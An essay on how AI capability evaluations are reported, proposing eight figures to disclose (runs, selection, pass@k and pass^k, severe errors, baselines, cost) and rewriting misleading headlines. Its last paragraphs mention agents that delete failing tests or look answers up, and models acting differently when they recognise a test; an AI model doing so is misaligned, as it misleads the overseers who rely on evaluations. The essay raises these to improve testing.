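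Capability reports sometimes omit the number of failed attempts, as OpenAI's May 2026 announcement about the unit distance problem did. For the company's October results, the number of problems attempted was public, so readers could calculate a success rate.

Some claims that matter for safety, such as Nolla's figure for how often clinicians agreed with its prescriptions, leave out the severity of errors. OpenAI had professionals rate the severity of GPT-5's failures on GDPval, which shows that a developer can collect this information.

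Details also get lost between technical reports and news stories. METR gives a success rate with each time horizon, but the headline about "a week's worth" of work left it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments without well-designed evaluations may have to rely on "incomplete, misleading, or selectively reported information". Better technical reports will help only if the most important details reach the summary that officials read.

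### Eight items to report

A short list would cover most of the problems in these reports:

1. The number of cases and runs, and the test setup. The first two numbers show how much evidence there is. The setup includes the prompt, the tools and the grading method, any of which can change a score by more than the gap between competing models.
2. How the testers selected the outputs. Readers need to know how many attempts, settings and model versions the testers tried, and whether a test suite, a vote or a person picked the winner. A user who lacks the same selector won't get the same results.
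3. The average score for a single attempt, with a margin of error. This is usually the best guide to what a user will get from one request. NIST has shown, with results from 22 models, that more elaborate statistical models can often measure the uncertainty more precisely, but ExecutiveGov notes that this depends on specifying them correctly.
4. Pass@k and pass^k for the same stated *k*. Together they show whether retrying is likely to help and whether users can depend on a system that worked once. Five is a reasonable default, since several of the studies already use it, but *k* should be higher if users will make many attempts.
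5. Scores for the groups of cases where the system does worst, with the size of each group. An average can hide a serious weakness, such as missing collapsed lungs in untreated patients.
6. The number of severe errors, the number of outputs checked and the definition of "severe". If testers found none in 100 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
7. The human baseline, including who the people were, how many took part, what they could use and how the testers counted ties. "Better than humans" means little if the humans were Reddit users writing one-line summaries, or doctors who couldn't look anything up.
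8. The cost of each successful result, including failed attempts and checking. If an attempt costs $1, a check costs $20 and half of the attempts succeed, each success costs $42, even though the developer could advertise a price of $1.

The group sizes in the fifth item matter because the worst of many small groups will look bad by luck alone. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on every case, and a tester divides 600 cases into 20 groups of 30. On average, the lowest-scoring group would have a success rate of about 66%. A reader who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the system had a weakness.

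Some claims don't need every item. If a model finds a proof that anyone can check, pass^k is irrelevant to whether the theorem is true, but the number of problems attempted and the cost still help readers judge how often the model could do it again. Testers should say when they haven't measured something relevant, because readers may otherwise assume there was no problem to report.

### Three headlines rewritten

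The first column below gives headlines a journalist could have written about the studies of book summaries, repeated coding attempts and Microsoft's diagnostic system. The second gives versions that include the most important missing information, and the third gives details for the story's first paragraph.

| Original | Rewritten | First paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| "AI matches human book summaries 5% of the time" | "AI book summaries are much worse than human ones on average, but one in 20 reaches the human average" | People rated 120 AI summaries of 40 popular books. Trained writers who had read the books wrote the human versions. |
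| "Cheap AI model beats the best coding system, 56% to 43%" | "Cheap coding agent fixes 16% of software issues in one attempt and 56% in 250" | Automated tests picked out the successful attempts at 300 issues. A rival fixed 43% in one attempt. Making all 250 attempts at every issue would have cost about $540. |
| "AI is four times as accurate as doctors" | "AI diagnoses 86% of difficult published cases, while doctors without reference materials diagnose 20%" | The AI tried 304 cases, and 21 generalist doctors tried 56 of them. The estimated cost per case was $7,184 for the AI and $2,963 for the doctors. The study didn't measure false alarms in healthy people. |

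The rewritten headlines are longer, but each fits in one sentence. The coding story still lacks a figure for consistency, which the researchers could calculate from the same 250 runs. For the medical story, a journalist writing after October 2026 should use the newer comparison, which includes doctors who could consult reference materials.

### Whether the extra figures are worth it

The most practical objection to the list is cost. Running every case five times costs five times as much as running it once. If a tester can afford only a fixed number of runs, repeating cases also makes the average less precise. With *N* runs in total and *K* runs per case, Miller's formula gives

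Variance of the average = (*K* × variation between cases + variation between runs) / *N*

This is smallest when *K* is 1, so a tester who wants only the average should run as many different cases as possible, once each.

Testers can get both kinds of information with fewer runs if they run every case once and repeat only a random sample. On a 500-case benchmark, running all the cases once and 100 of them four more times takes 900 runs instead of 2,500, and it would measure pass^5 to within about 10 points. A rough estimate of consistency is far better than none, though the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether less expensive versions of tests count as good practice.

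Cost remains a strong objection when experts have to grade the work or when severe errors are rare. Grading five attempts at each of GDPval's 220 released tasks, with three graders per attempt, would take more than 3,300 hours of professionals' time for every model. Showing that a system makes severe errors in fewer than one in 1,000 outputs takes about 3,000 outputs with no severe errors. Small developers may not be able to afford either, so a report may have to state a high upper limit on the error rate and let the buyer decide whether to accept it.

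Some readers want just one number. A report can give one in the headline if the writer chooses it to suit the decision and puts the other figures below. For most readers, the average for a single attempt is the best choice. Medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE, which, as Oh explains, rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. An AI report could similarly put "based on one run of 50 tasks" beside its main figure. Wanting a single number is a fairly weak reason to leave out such a note, since a few extra words don't prevent anyone from remembering the number.

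A longer list also gives developers more figures to choose from, which is more worrying. Suppose two models are equally good, and a developer compares them on eight independent measures. The newer model has about an 18% chance of looking significantly better on at least one, compared with 2.5% on a single measure. In practice the measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a developer could still headline whichever measure had improved most with each release.

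Clinical researchers deal with this problem by naming a main outcome before a trial begins. AI developers could do the same and keep that measure for each new model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already describes preregistration (agreeing on the methods and aims before collecting data) as best practice. But a company that tests its own models in private could write the plan after seeing the results, so the objection stays fairly strong unless someone outside the company holds the plan. A complete table at least shows readers which figures the headline left out.

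Developers may also try to game the new measures. An agent could improve its consistency score by giving up on every task it might fail, so the report needs to show the average beside that score. A company could define "severe" so narrowly that almost nothing counts, or merge a group of cases with weak results into a larger group. Standard definitions for each field would make both harder.

Cheating on the test is harder to deal with because it can raise the average, pass@k and pass^k at once. The network's examples include agents that look up answers online or delete the tests they are failing. Hidden questions help prevent some of this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary program in which NIST runs models on data that their developers haven't seen. The program started small in 2026, and NIST warned against reading too much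 into the early results.

Hidden questions don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The network advises testers to report any sign of this in what the model writes. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure that, so a developer could report all eight items honestly and still give a misleading picture of how the model behaves in ordinary use.
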